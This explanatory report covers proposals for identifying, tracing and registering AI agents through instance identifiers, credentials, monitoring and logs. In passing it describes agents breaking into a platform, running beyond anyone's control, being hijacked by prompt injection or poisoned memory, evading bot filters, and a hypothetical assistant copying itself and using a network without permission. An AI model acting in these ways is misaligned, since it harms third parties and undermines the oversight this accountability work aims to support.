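# Proposals for identifying and registering AI agents

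## What AI agents are and why their actions are hard to trace

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions in the world, such as sending messages or spending money, with little human direction. Computer scientists have built agents for decades, but older ones mostly did one narrow job each. Current agents run on language models, the technology behind chatbots, and attempt a much wider range of work, such as comparing products, filling in forms, writing software and buying things. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from other software in two ways. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent also deals with outsiders, such as a flight-booking site. An agent can also work from a vague request, while a traditional program follows steps that somebody spelled out in advance.

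Both differences matter when something goes wrong. The outsider never chose the agent and may know nothing about it, and perhaps nobody told the agent to do what it did. Because an agent is not a legal person, nobody can sue or fine it, so an injured party has to find a human or a company responsible for it. Since 2023 researchers have proposed that agents carry identifiers, prove who authorised them, or appear in a register, to make the responsible party easier to find.

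In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was eventually traced to OpenAI. Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance, and Hendrycks and Wu, who work at the Center for AI Safety, doubt that such attacks will always be traceable (2026). An attacker might deploy agents and conceal who deployed them, or an agent that no human controls might run on poorly monitored computers. In either case, the victims would have no one to pursue.

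### Model, deployment and instance

Suppose a travel company offers an assistant in its phone app. The assistant runs on a model, a large file of numbers that an AI developer produced by training. The travel company pays for access to the model, writes instructions that turn it into a travel assistant, connects it to search and payment tools, and opens it to customers. This set-up is a deployment, and the travel company is the deployer. When a customer, Maria, asks the app for a hotel room in Lisbon, an agent starts running with her conversation and card details. That running agent is an instance, defined roughly by one user and one history of interaction. Thousands of other customers may have their own instances at the same time.

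Maria is both the user and the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. These roles can belong to different parties, as when an office worker types the request but the employer is the principal. The hotel is the counterparty. If the assistant starts a second agent to handle part of the job, that agent is a sub-agent. The developer and deployer can be the same firm, as when OpenAI runs its own models for the public. Some people run agents for themselves on hardware they own or rent, so there may also be no deployer.

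The distinctions matter because a fault can arise at one level without affecting the others, so knowing only which model was involved gives little information. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, draw much the same distinctions and locate most weaknesses in the deployment, where an attacker can insert false instructions or steal a password without touching the model. Instances of one deployment also differ from each other, according to Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) in *IDs for AI Systems*, because users instruct them differently, attackers hijack some of them, and some malfunction.

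### What the hotel sees

Maria wants a hotel room for two nights for under 300 euros. Her assistant starts a sub-agent and passes it the dates and the price limit. The sub-agent opens a web browser on a server that the travel company rents from a cloud provider, finds a room, fills in the hotel's form and submits it.

At the other end, the hotel's web server receives requests. Each comes from an IP address, the number the network uses to route the reply. Each also carries a User-Agent header, a line of text in which the visiting software gives its own name. The requests may also include an API key or a login token, secret strings the hotel issued earlier to recognise a partner or a customer. The form contains Maria's name and card number.

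This information is enough if the booking goes well, because the hotel has been paid and has no reason to care what filled in the form. But if the sub-agent books forty rooms and cancels them all the night before, the hotel will want to know which agent did it, who is responsible for it and whom to call to stop it. None of the clues it has can fully answer those questions.

When an AI agent runs in the cloud, its IP address identifies the cloud provider but not who the agent is acting for. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft for the body that writes the internet's technical standards, explains that the cloud platform owns the address and publishes it in a list. The agent's company also publishes the address as its own, but little connects this second list to the company actually renting the machine. Cloudflare, which screens traffic for a large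 share of the world's websites, adds that several users, services or even companies may share an address, and that the ranges change over time. Muse, Meta's personal agent, runs in a virtual machine in the cloud. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a count by the bot-detection firm DataDome in which 99.3% of sampled Muse requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure.

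The declared name is even less reliable, since anyone can put any name in the header. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) says that a significant portion of the requests from bots calling themselves ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity came from outside those companies' infrastructure. Those bots were crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, but agents use the same header. The opposite problem is just as common. An agent that drives an ordinary Chrome browser often identifies itself as Chrome, sometimes only so that pages display properly, and the hotel then has no sign that an agent visited.

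An API key works better, but only at the service that issued it. The hotel can recognise the travel company by the key it gave them, but an airline that dealt with the same agent an hour earlier can't match its own record with the hotel's. Agents could agree a separate secret with every website they visit, but Meunier and Major consider that impractical beyond a few partnerships. Firms are also careless with keys and often have several agents share one, so the log records them as a single visitor. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identity, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and others let them use an employee's login.

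The hotel can still find Maria if the sub-agent logged in to her loyalty account. How well an account identifies a person depends on the service. A bank has to verify its customers' legal identity, whereas many websites know only a pseudonym and an email address. An account also doesn't distinguish between agents acting for the same user. Maria may have a travel assistant, a price-watching agent and an agent built into her browser, all using the same login. If any of them cancels the rooms, the hotel's records will attribute the cancellation to Maria.

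Even a correct guess at the company would probably not narrow the search much. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI together sent 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security observed in October 2026. The requests also contain nothing that connects the sub-agent with the assistant that started it. The travel company's logs may well contain this information, so tracing is often possible with the deployer's help. But the hotel has to know which deployer to ask, and the deployer has to have kept the records and be willing to check them. If the agent is self-hosted, there is no such company to ask.

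### How much web traffic comes from agents

The same gaps make agents hard to count. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) covers 9.8 million visitors to client websites over 30 days ending in late November 2026. Agents browsing on a person's behalf made up 0.2% of visitors, and other bots made up 44%. Excluding those other bots, about one visitor in 300 was an agent. The data come from only a few dozen customers of a firm that sells agent detection, who probably signed up because bots were already bothering them. The count also includes only agents that the firm's software can recognise. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that agents that imitate human browsing routinely get past filters, and these are counted as human. The true share of agents may therefore be higher.

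In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a 2026 Cloudflare post, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear announce the arrival of the "agentic Internet" because more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. Hadfield and colleagues use the same figure to illustrate the spread of agents, but it is weak evidence for that because it includes every kind of bot, such as the crawlers that index pages for search engines or gather text for training models. They also quote an increase of more than 1,700% in requests from agents, which is better evidence. DataDome counted 58.2 million requests from browser-driven agents on its network in September 2026, up from 12.5 million in August. Agents are also unusually likely to act on the sites they visit. Packer cites a Microsoft study in which a quarter of agent sessions reached a checkout page.

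### The tools that the proposals borrow

Most proposals for identifying agents reuse parts that already secure online banking and ordinary web browsing.

The basic part is the public-key signature. A program generates a pair of linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). It computes a short string, the signature, from the private key and a message. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. The scheme relies on the difficulty of working out the private key from the public one. An impostor can easily copy a declared name but cannot sign without the private key. Meunier and Major's draft would have bots sign their web requests this way. A valid signature shows that a holder of the key signed the message, but not who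 that holder is or whether they mean well.

Somebody still has to establish whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, and the organisation that signs it is a certificate authority. Web browsers come with a list of authorities that their makers trust. When Maria opens the hotel's site herself, the hotel's server presents its certificate and her browser checks the authority's signature, so she can be confident that she has reached the real owner of that web address. The owner may still be dishonest, since a swindler can get a certificate for their own domain. On today's web it is mostly sites that prove their identity to visitors, but under the agent proposals visitors would also prove theirs to sites.

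A login token lets a piece of software act for a person at one service without knowing the person's password. The usual standard is OAuth, which is also used to let people log in to websites with a Google account. The travel assistant sends Maria to the login page of the hotel's loyalty programme. She signs in and approves a list of permissions, and the programme issues the assistant a token to attach to its later requests. The token covers only what she approved, and the programme can cancel it or let it expire. OAuth works well for a single step like this, but poorly when an agent passes its authority on to other agents.

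A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder carries and shows to whoever asks, like a driving licence. The issuer might be a government confirming someone's age, or an auditor confirming that an agent passed a safety test. Anyone shown the credential can check the signature against the issuer's public key without contacting the issuer. Some versions let the holder reveal a single fact, such as being over 18, and withhold the rest.

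A register is a list, kept by a government or another third party, that matches identifiers with the people responsible. It involves no cryptography. Hadfield and colleagues compare it to licence plate registration. A passer-by can learn little from a plate number, but the registry can trace it to the car's owner. This works only if the entries are accurate and cars display their plates.

### How agent IDs differ from watermarks, CAPTCHAs and system cards

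An identifier is a unique string that refers to an agent, a deployment or a model. An agent ID is an identifier with information attached, such as the deployer's name or a list of past incidents. Several better-known measures sound similar, and Chan and colleagues discuss each of them in *IDs for AI Systems*.

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. It is meant to detect that a visitor is not human, but it does not identify which bot the visitor is. Chan and colleagues suggest that sites might one day let agents skip the puzzle if they show an ID. Proof of personhood shows that a unique human is present without revealing who, and it does not identify AI systems either. It can work together with agent IDs, since an ID might include proof that a real person is behind the agent.

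Watermarks are hidden patterns in text or images that identify them as AI-generated. An agent booking a hotel produces almost nothing to watermark, only a name, two dates and a card number. A watermark can include the agent's ID, but without that ID it shows only that the content came from an AI system.

A system card is a document in which a developer describes an AI system, its intended uses and its test results. An agent ID can link to this card, but the same card applies to every instance of the system, so the hotel could not learn from it whose agent had booked the forty rooms.

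## What agent identifiers were first meant to achieve

The proposal to give agents IDs began as one of seven practices that Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues suggested for keeping agents safe and accountable in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper. They illustrate the problem with a shopping assistant whose user asks for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake, and which instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained the model better, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the airline could have required a human's consent, and the user could have withheld the credit card, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated, because whoever expects to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it.

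Attributability, one of the seven practices, deals with cases where nobody can realistically prevent the harm, such as a criminal who uses an agent to defraud strangers. Each agent instance would have a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that could be traced to its user and other accountable parties. This may deter a fraudster who expects the police to trace the agent. IDs would be optional, and agents could stay anonymous in many circumstances, but a business that handles money or private data could refuse to deal with an agent that didn't show one. Shavit and colleagues expect criminals to try hard to forge IDs. They also point out that an ID helps only those who interact with the agent. If an agent helps a hacker write attack software, the victims can't ask for its ID because they never deal with the agent.

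Shutting agents down is a separate practice in the white paper, and IDs have a smaller part in it. Normally the user should be able to stop an agent. If the user can't or won't, the deployer or the data centre could, but they would have to know roughly which agents they are running, and keeping a record of agent IDs is one way to do that.

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, was more worried about agents that nobody is watching any more. He published an essay on controlling AI agents in *The Atlantic* in July 2024 and explained it that October in the podcast *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). Someone with a grudge might pay $500 for an agent to harass a named person wherever they appear online. The harassment would continue even if the customer forgot the grudge.

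Zittrain proposes that agents attach a label to the data they send. The label would mark the sender as an agent and give a way to reach the person or program that started it. Like a licence plate, it would not have to reveal the owner's name. To encourage people to use labels, the law could cap the damages they owe if a labelled agent causes harm. Unlabelled agents would then look suspicious, for instance to a pizzeria that received an order for a thousand pizzas from one.

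The label could also limit how long an agent runs. Data packets on the internet already have such a limit, called time to live. Each router lowers a packet's counter before passing it on, and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. Zittrain proposes that an agent similarly stop after a set number of steps until a human restarts it. This could stop a forgotten agent even if nobody could find its owner. Routers enforce the limit on packets, but the deployer would presumably have to enforce it on agents.

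### Visibility into agents

Chan, Ezell and colleagues made the most detailed early case for identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They use "visibility" to mean information about who uses AI agents, where, how and why. They want this information about agents already in use, because tests before release can't show what users will connect an agent to or ask it to do.

Five risks motivate the paper. An agent could let an untrained person commit a crime that used to require experts, so investigators need to know how people use agents and who was behind a harmful one. People and institutions may also come to rely on agents for legal or financial work that they can't check themselves. A fault could then go unnoticed, or the agent could become too disruptive to switch off, and nobody can judge that danger without knowing how far society relies on agents. Other harms build up slowly.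 If a company uses an agent for years to find, interview, hire and assess staff, a bias in the agent's choices may become apparent only when somebody compares many companies.

Agents can also cause problems together that none would cause alone. Chan and colleagues give the example of the 2010 flash crash, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and destabilised the market. Agents built on the same model may share its weaknesses and fail at the same time. An agent can also start sub-agents, each of which can malfunction or be compromised by an attacker. Stopping the original agent may leave its sub-agents running, and Chan and colleagues knew of no method for detecting when an agent has created a sub-agent.

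The underlying problem is older than AI. When one party delegates work to another, the one doing the work usually knows more about it and may not do what the other wants. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and it is why employers review their staff's performance and shareholders commission audits. Noam Kolt, a co-author of both the visibility paper and *IDs for AI Systems*, applies the theory to AI in *Governing AI Agents* (2024). Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on AI agents. Bonuses and the threat of dismissal have little effect on software, and a human supervisor can't keep up with the speed and number of its actions. Kolt concludes that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, partly to make their activity visible and partly to make someone liable for it.

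In the hotel example, Maria, the principal, can at least complain to the travel company. The hotel has no such contact, so an ID would be more useful to the hotel than to her.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

An identifier would do little about most of these risks by itself. Chan and colleagues propose it together with real-time monitoring and activity logs.

Monitoring software checks an agent's actions as they happen. The deployer, or a service that the agent is using, can then block an action or pause the agent until its user confirms, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. This doesn't require anyone to keep records, which matters to business customers with secrets to protect. But monitoring can catch only problems that are detectable immediately, such as an agent exceeding its permissions or sending out sensitive data.

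Logs record an agent's inputs and outputs. They can't interrupt anything, but an investigator can later search them for a pattern that nobody knew to look for at the time. For the hiring agent, that could mean keeping years of records, and combining the logs of several agents if the company replaced one with another. Long storage also makes logs the most intrusive of these measures for users.

The travel company can monitor and log everything its assistants do, while the hotel sees only its own bookings. If the hotel includes an identifier when it reports the forty cancelled rooms, the travel company can find the right log without searching through thousands. The hotel can also turn away agents whose IDs lack some guarantee, such as a security check. Detecting collusion also requires identifiers, because it takes several agents to fix prices and a monitor has to establish which ones dealt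 with each other.

The designer of an identifier must make three choices. The first is which of the agent's outputs will carry it. A request to a website can carry an extra line of text, while an image needs a watermark, which a hostile user may easily remove. It may be enough to mark only significant outputs, such as purchases or requests for large amounts of computing power. The second choice is who can see the identifier. In a payment, that could be the bank, the seller, the company that runs the bank's software, or all of them. The third is whether the identifier refers to one particular agent or shows only that some agent was involved. Investigators would prefer to know which agent it was, but that kind of identifier is harder to build because somebody has to vouch for where each agent came from.

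The identifier may be just a reference number. Chan and colleagues call the information attached to it an agent card. The card describes the underlying system, including its test results, its components and any past incidents. It also describes the instance, including who or what started it, which tools and permissions it has, how long it will run, and its goal, both as the user stated it and as the agent appears to be pursuing it. The card can also list the user, the developers, the company that supplies the computers, and other people the agent has dealt with. If a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams, it can use the identifier on the transactions to look up the card, find the deployer there, and ask the deployer to investigate or shut down the agent.

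A full card would reveal far more than a system card. If Maria uses agents for most of her affairs, a list of everyone they have dealt with would reveal much of her daily life. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that the amount of information should depend on the risk of the activity. Some entries would also be hard to fill in, since what an agent "appears" to be pursuing is a matter of interpretation. A 2026 article in AI Frontiers instead proposes "model deployment cards" that report how agents have behaved since their release. The article drew on a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies.

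### Four different aims

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after an internet standards meeting in San Francisco, Flanagan (2026) still wondered "why do we want to identify AI agents in the first place". The early proposals contain at least four answers, and each requires something different from an identifier.

Some people only want to know whether they are dealing with a machine, and for them a mark that means "an agent sent this" is enough. The mark doesn't have to be unique or traceable to anybody, but an ordinary person has to be able to notice it. A line of text that only a hotel's web server reads would not help a receptionist answering an agent's email.

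Finding out who was behind the forty cancelled rooms takes much more. The identifier must belong to only one agent, the hotel must have saved it, and someone must be able to link it to a person or company, perhaps months later. The hotel doesn't necessarily need to learn the name if a court or regulator can.

If the agent is still booking rooms, the hotel's priority is to stop it. The hotel has to quickly reach someone who can switch off this agent without switching off the thousands of others the travel company runs. That person doesn't need to know who Maria is. For this purpose, a phone number that someone at the travel company answers at night would be more useful than a copy of her passport.

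A government may want to know how many agents trade shares or give legal advice. For this it needs data on most of the agents doing such work, recorded in the same way, but it doesn't need to identify individual agents. Optional IDs suit this purpose poorly, because the agents that carry them may differ from those that don't. Chan and colleagues suggest that statistics based on identifiers could show how much agents operate in high-risk settings.

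In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop propose that governments combine information on how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and other effects follow. The combination matters because a rise in reported accidents could mean that agents have become more dangerous, or only that there are more of them. Identifiers could help connect accidents with usage figures, but governments could also learn a good deal without them, from surveys and company reports.

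### Three cases, with and without IDs

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues try out their proposal on three imagined cases and consider how people could manage without it.

One example, based on an idea credited to Zittrain, involves a user's agent that constantly searches many shops, search engines and discussion forums for things to recommend. It malfunctions without the user noticing, spams the forums and overloads other services. Each service can already protect itself by cancelling the agent's API key or blocking its IP address. But the agent can move on to services it hasn't used before, and the forum and the shop can't match their records. If the agent carried an ID, the deployer would receive several reports about the same agent and could switch it off.

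The services could also warn the user, who might stop the agent without an ID. Chan and colleagues therefore present IDs as a backup for users who are careless or have too many agents to supervise. They are unsure how much harm such an agent would do and whether deployers would respond to the reports. This is still their most convincing case, because the user has no reason to hide and would presumably want the agent stopped.

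In another case, a user is about to share sensitive data with someone else's agent but fears a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in something an agent reads to take control of the agent. An auditor, or the agent's deployer, searches the agent's history, finds no such instructions and adds a certificate to its ID. The auditor could instead send the certificate directly to the user, but the user would still need some identifier to be sure that it belonged to this agent. The case for an identifier is therefore strong here, although none of the four aims above covers helping a user decide whether to trust an agent before anything goes wrong.

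A drawback of the certificate is that the auditor gets to read the agent's whole history. Chan and colleagues suggest that the auditor could test the agent instead. Either way, the result may not stay valid for long, because the next web page the agent reads could contain an attack.

The last case resembles the fraud that Shavit and colleagues had in mind. A criminal has an agent run a telephone scam, and the agent starts many sub-agents, possibly with several deployers, to make the calls. The telephone company saves each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user.

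Without IDs, the police could get the IP addresses from the telephone company, if it kept them, and ask internet providers who was using them. Chan and colleagues concede that IDs might only save time here. Shavit and colleagues mention another route, finding out who controls the bank account that an agent pays into.

The criminal also has strong reason to avoid IDs. Some deployers may not issue them, and people who host their own agents can leave them out. Chan and colleagues note that a user can also break the link between two agents by copying text from one into the other by hand. The telephone company could refuse to serve agents without IDs, but it would have to recognise which of its customers are agents, which the hotel already struggled to do.

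### Experiments before mandates

In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues offer a range of options and ask for more research on the costs, but say they are not calling for immediate implementation. Their *IDs for AI Systems* goes a little further and recommends "limited experimentation", starting with large payments and with services through which agents can contact people. It suggests that a service might limit how many requests an agent without an ID can make, but should still let the agent in. Shavit and colleagues end their discussion of attributability with open questions, including whether the certificate authorities that vouch for websites could also vouch for agents. OpenAI offered research grants of $10,000 to $100,000 alongside their paper.

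Chan and colleagues are cautious partly because of privacy, but they also worry about who would gain power. If banks and shops accept only agents from approved deployers, people will have to choose among those deployers, even if they all keep excessive logs or none supports the user's language. One remedy would be a free service that issues IDs to anyone who runs an agent, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues certificates to websites. Chan and colleagues also favour trying voluntary standards first, to learn where identifiers are useful before laws require them. They admit that such standards may reveal little about malicious users, who have no reason to adopt them.

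Zittrain sees more danger in waiting, and compares AI models hidden inside other products to asbestos, which was useful until it turned out to be harmful, and by then it was hard to know where it was. Labelling agents when people deploy them would be much easier than finding them later. But the liability cap Zittrain suggests would only reward people for labelling their agents, so it would give no incentive to anyone who expects never to be caught.

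## Whether an identifier names a model, a deployment or a single instance

An agent's identifier could refer to its model, its deployment or the running instance. A model identifier shows which model has a flaw, a deployment identifier shows which company runs the product, and an instance identifier shows which running agent did something.

Suppose researchers discover that one version of a model obeys instructions hidden in web pages. The developer has to recall that version and reach every company that built a product on it. The travel company's deployment identifier would lead to only one of the affected products. An instance identifier would lead to only one conversation, while new conversations with the same flaw kept starting.

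If the model is sound but the travel company has instructed its assistant to reserve several rooms for each customer and cancel the spares, the hotel should complain to the travel company, because the same model may behave well in other products and stopping one instance would leave the instruction in place for the next customer. But if only Maria's assistant is misbehaving, because it read a malicious web page, the travel company needs the instance identifier to shut down hers alone.

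Services that recognise agents today mostly recognise the deployment. McGuinness (2026) explains in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, a draft extension to OAuth, that an agent platform registers one client identifier and runs many agents under it, so a service that receives their tokens can't tell the agents apart. McGuinness would add a compulsory identifier for the instance and optional fields for the platform and the model. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a similar proposal, also separates provider, model and instance. However, its "agent provider" may be the organisation that trained, deployed or hosts the agent, so a hotel trying to identify the travel company that deployed an agent could find the model's developer instead.

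### An identifier for every instance

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues attach the identifier to the instance. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which refers to one particular Boeing 747 but can also lead to safety records for every 747. The name of an aircraft type isn't enough to find a particular aircraft.

They define an instance by a context window and an initial user. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, which in a chat is roughly the conversation so far, so an instance is much the same as a chat session. They chose this definition because two instances don't affect each other unless they communicate or change something they share, such as a bank account. The hotel has good reason to care what Maria's assistant did an hour ago, and much less reason to care about a stranger's.

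An appendix to the paper defines an instance more generally. An instance begins when somebody loads a system for a user, and it consists of that user and the history of interaction that follows. The user can be a person, a group or another piece of software. A sub-agent is therefore an instance too, and its initial user is the agent that started it.

An instance in this sense isn't a program running on a particular machine. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues point out that one piece of hardware may process requests from several instances together, and a single conversation can move between machines. Cloud companies already issue certificates, which Otsuka and colleagues call workload identities, to running programs. Such a certificate can show which program is running on a server, but that doesn't show that the program is handling Maria's conversation.

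The identifier has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the first part, and the second is unique to each instance. Chan and colleagues use "system" to mean a model together with the software that runs it, such as ChatGPT with GPT-4. The first part therefore identifies something close to a deployment, and it should change when the model changes.

The identifier doesn't list the model separately, so recalling a model depends on the information attached to the identifier. If a travel company buys access to a developer's system and builds a product on it, Chan and colleagues want the product's ID to link to the developer's ID or repeat its contents. Hadfield and colleagues similarly propose that each agent's profile include a "bill of materials" that lists the underlying models.

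Chan and colleagues call any attached information an attribute. An attribute may concern the agent's behaviour, properties, context (such as its instructions and stored memory) or relationships to other agents. The same kind of information can vary in how much it covers. A list of incidents might include only those involving this instance, those involving any of Maria's instances, those between hospitals and one version of the system, or those involving any version. A hotel that reads "three incidents" needs to know which list it is looking at, because three incidents are very few for a system with a million users but would be a good reason to refuse a particular agent.

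For a first trial, Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a system card, a database of the system's incidents, and links to the instance's ancestors and descendants. An instance's descendants are those it created or that were copied from it, and it is their ancestor.

### A worked example

Suppose the travel company's system has the identifier `travel-1`. Real identifiers could be random strings, but short ones are easier to follow.

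Maria opens a new chat, and the company gives it the identifier `travel-1:a1`. She asks for a hotel in Lisbon, dislikes the suggestion and asks for another. The app lets her continue from both answers, so the conversation splits into two branches, one about hotels by the river and one about hotels in the old town. What happens in one branch need not affect the other, so Chan and colleagues would give each its own identifier, here `travel-1:a2` and `travel-1:a3`, and link both to `travel-1:a1`.

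The old-town branch then starts three sub-agents. Two run at the travel company, where one compares prices and the other reads reviews. The third makes the reservation and runs at a separate booking company, whose system is `booker-5`. That company issues the identifier `booker-5:k7`.

Maria closes the app and returns to the old-town conversation a week later. Chan and colleagues tentatively recommend that a reloaded instance keep its identifier, because its earlier incidents and context still help explain its behaviour. Under this recommendation, Maria's instance remains `travel-1:a3`. The company could instead issue `travel-1:a4` with a link to `travel-1:a3`, which would preserve the same information.

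| Identifier | What it refers to | Ancestor | Descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| `travel-1:a1` | The conversation before it split | None | `travel-1:a2`, `travel-1:a3` |
| `travel-1:a2` | The riverside branch | `travel-1:a1` | None |
| `travel-1:a3` | The old-town branch, before and after the reload | `travel-1:a1` | `travel-1:b1`, `travel-1:b2`, `booker-5:k7` |
| `travel-1:b1` | The sub-agent comparing prices | `travel-1:a3` | None |
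| `travel-1:b2` | The sub-agent reading reviews | `travel-1:a3` | None |
| `booker-5:k7` | The sub-agent making the reservation | `travel-1:a3` | None |

If the reservation agent books forty rooms, the hotel can report `booker-5:k7` to the booking company. The booking company follows the link to `travel-1:a3` and contacts the travel company, which can stop that branch and its other sub-agents while Maria's riverside conversation continues. This works only if the travel company passed on its own identifier when it started the outside agent, and the booking company kept that identifier.

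The riverside branch may still be worth checking. If the malicious web page entered the conversation before the split, both branches have it in their history, and the riverside branch could misbehave next. Chan and colleagues accept that a problem in one branch can be relevant to another, but leave open how much of this information an ID should include. A company may also have to leave out an ancestor's details to protect a user's privacy.

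Combined or retrained systems also need new identifiers. If Maria asks the travel company's software to merge her two branches and pick the best hotel, the resulting composite gets a new identifier, say `travel-1:c1`, with links to `travel-1:a2` and `travel-1:a3`, because both branches could continue separately. If the company fine-tunes its model (trains it further on new examples), the system may behave differently, so the company should change the first part of the identifier, perhaps to `travel-2`, and link it to `travel-1`. Chan and colleagues hesitate to attach a description of the new training data, because users may expect that data to stay private.

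### Copies, memory and changing models

The scheme depends on the deployer noticing that a new instance comes from an old one, so copying text by hand defeats it. If Maria pastes her old-town conversation into a new chat, the new agent will get an identifier with no ancestor. A deployer could look for similar text across each user's conversations, but Chan and colleagues think such an invasive check may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. The check would also miss text that Maria pasted into another company's product.

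If Maria reloads the same saved conversation on both her phone and her laptop, two agents may be running as `travel-1:a3`. The company would have to notice this and treat them as branches, or the identifier would no longer refer to only one agent.

Merging can also happen where no deployer can observe it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose program combines answers from two agents, run by different deployers, into its own output. Each deployer sees an ordinary conversation, so neither has reason to issue an identifier for the combination.

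Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their basic definition of an instance leaves out memory. This weakens the definition, because many assistants now store facts about a user and use them in later chats. If a malicious web page gets Maria's assistant to store a false instruction, every chat she opens afterwards may follow it. These chats share a memory, so they aren't independent, even though each has a new identifier and no ancestor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also by Chan and colleagues, counts memory, tools and the history of interaction as part of the instance. This describes a modern assistant better, but it doesn't settle what to do when several instances use the same memory. The memory store could have its own identifier, and each chat's ID could link to it.

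An agent that manages Maria's travel for a year may run on several models in that time. If the travel company replaces the model and changes the system identifier, as the rule for new models requires, `travel-1:a3` becomes `travel-2:a3`, and a hotel that blocked the agent under its old identifier might let it back in. Some products also switch between a fast model and a slower, more careful one within a conversation, so the identifier could change from one message to the next.

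McGuinness's draft avoids this by keeping the instance and the model in separate fields. The instance identifier must stay the same for the agent's life, even if the agent gets new cryptographic keys. The platform may not give it to another agent while anyone could still need it for an audit. The model field records only the main model, so the agent can send an occasional task to another one. If the platform changes the main model, it must issue new evidence before the agent can get more login tokens. The hotel could then keep blocking the same agent and learn that its model had changed.

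Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to work for agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as for those that last 20 years. A 20-millisecond agent will be gone before anybody can ask for its shutdown, but its identifier is still useful for finding the agent it descends from, which may be running and starting more like it. Somebody must keep the record after the agent stops, and a task that involves thousands of short-lived agents will produce thousands of records. Chan and colleagues suggest that the right storage period may depend on the field, and note that banks already have to keep certain records for set periods.

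### Whether "which agent is this?" has one answer

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a family's internet connection. The copies consult agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because something on the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the helper agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

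An investigator would count them as eighteen agents, because one may have approved the connection while the others were measuring network speed. A developer correcting a flaw in the model has only one thing to fix. A court deciding who should pay may not need to count the agents at all, provided it can connect the harmful one to the right person or company. Arbel and colleagues also want to tell agents apart by their goals, because they think the law should sometimes penalise the agent itself.

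Otsuka and colleagues warn that one agent identity can run as hundreds of copies at once, which could swamp a vote or a reputation system. Giving each copy its own identifier would reveal them, but a fair vote would still have to count the people behind the copies rather than the copies themselves.

Philosophers have a related dispute over what would have a mind if an AI system had one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the candidates that David Chalmers considers. Chalmers rejects the model, partly because it doesn't change during a conversation, whereas an instance does. He also considers the hardware running the model, and the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Under this last option, a conversation would involve more than one mind if the product switched models partway through. Chalmers therefore proposes the "thread", a series of such runs in which each takes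 over the conversation from the one before. *Where is the Mind?* argues against the thread and accepts that one conversation could involve several minds.

The travel company can shut down Maria's assistant without settling this dispute. In practice, it needs to stop the thread that is continuing her conversation. To find out which model made a mistake, it needs a record of each switch. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that ordinary users feel able to recognise Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from its behaviour without answering the philosophical questions. But the same character appears in a vast number of conversations, so recognising it wouldn't help a hotel find a particular one.

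An identifier scheme therefore doesn't need a single correct definition of an agent. Chan and colleagues note that links to ancestors make several definitions equivalent for their purposes. In the worked example, the old-town branch could include the conversation before the split or begin just after it, and an investigator would find the same history either way. The boundary matters more for a shutdown, because an order to stop `travel-1:a3` has to specify whether it also covers the three sub-agents.

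### Later proposals on lineage and change

Newer proposals disagree about how much an agent can change and still keep its credentials. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that names the agent's model and contains a hash of its tools. A hash is a short string computed from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different string. A service grants access only if the hash of the agent's current tools matches the one in the certificate. If an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code gains a web browser, the certificate stops working until a person or organisation approves the new tool.

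Changes to an agent's memory or conversation don't invalidate Zhou's certificate. If they did, every message would invalidate it. Zhou argues that tools determine what an agent can do, while the conversation influences what it chooses to do. But an agent with a false instruction in its memory would also keep a valid certificate, and Zhou relies on separate logs to trace such problems. For tools whose code is secret, the hash covers only the public description, so the supplier could change how the tool works without invalidating the certificate.

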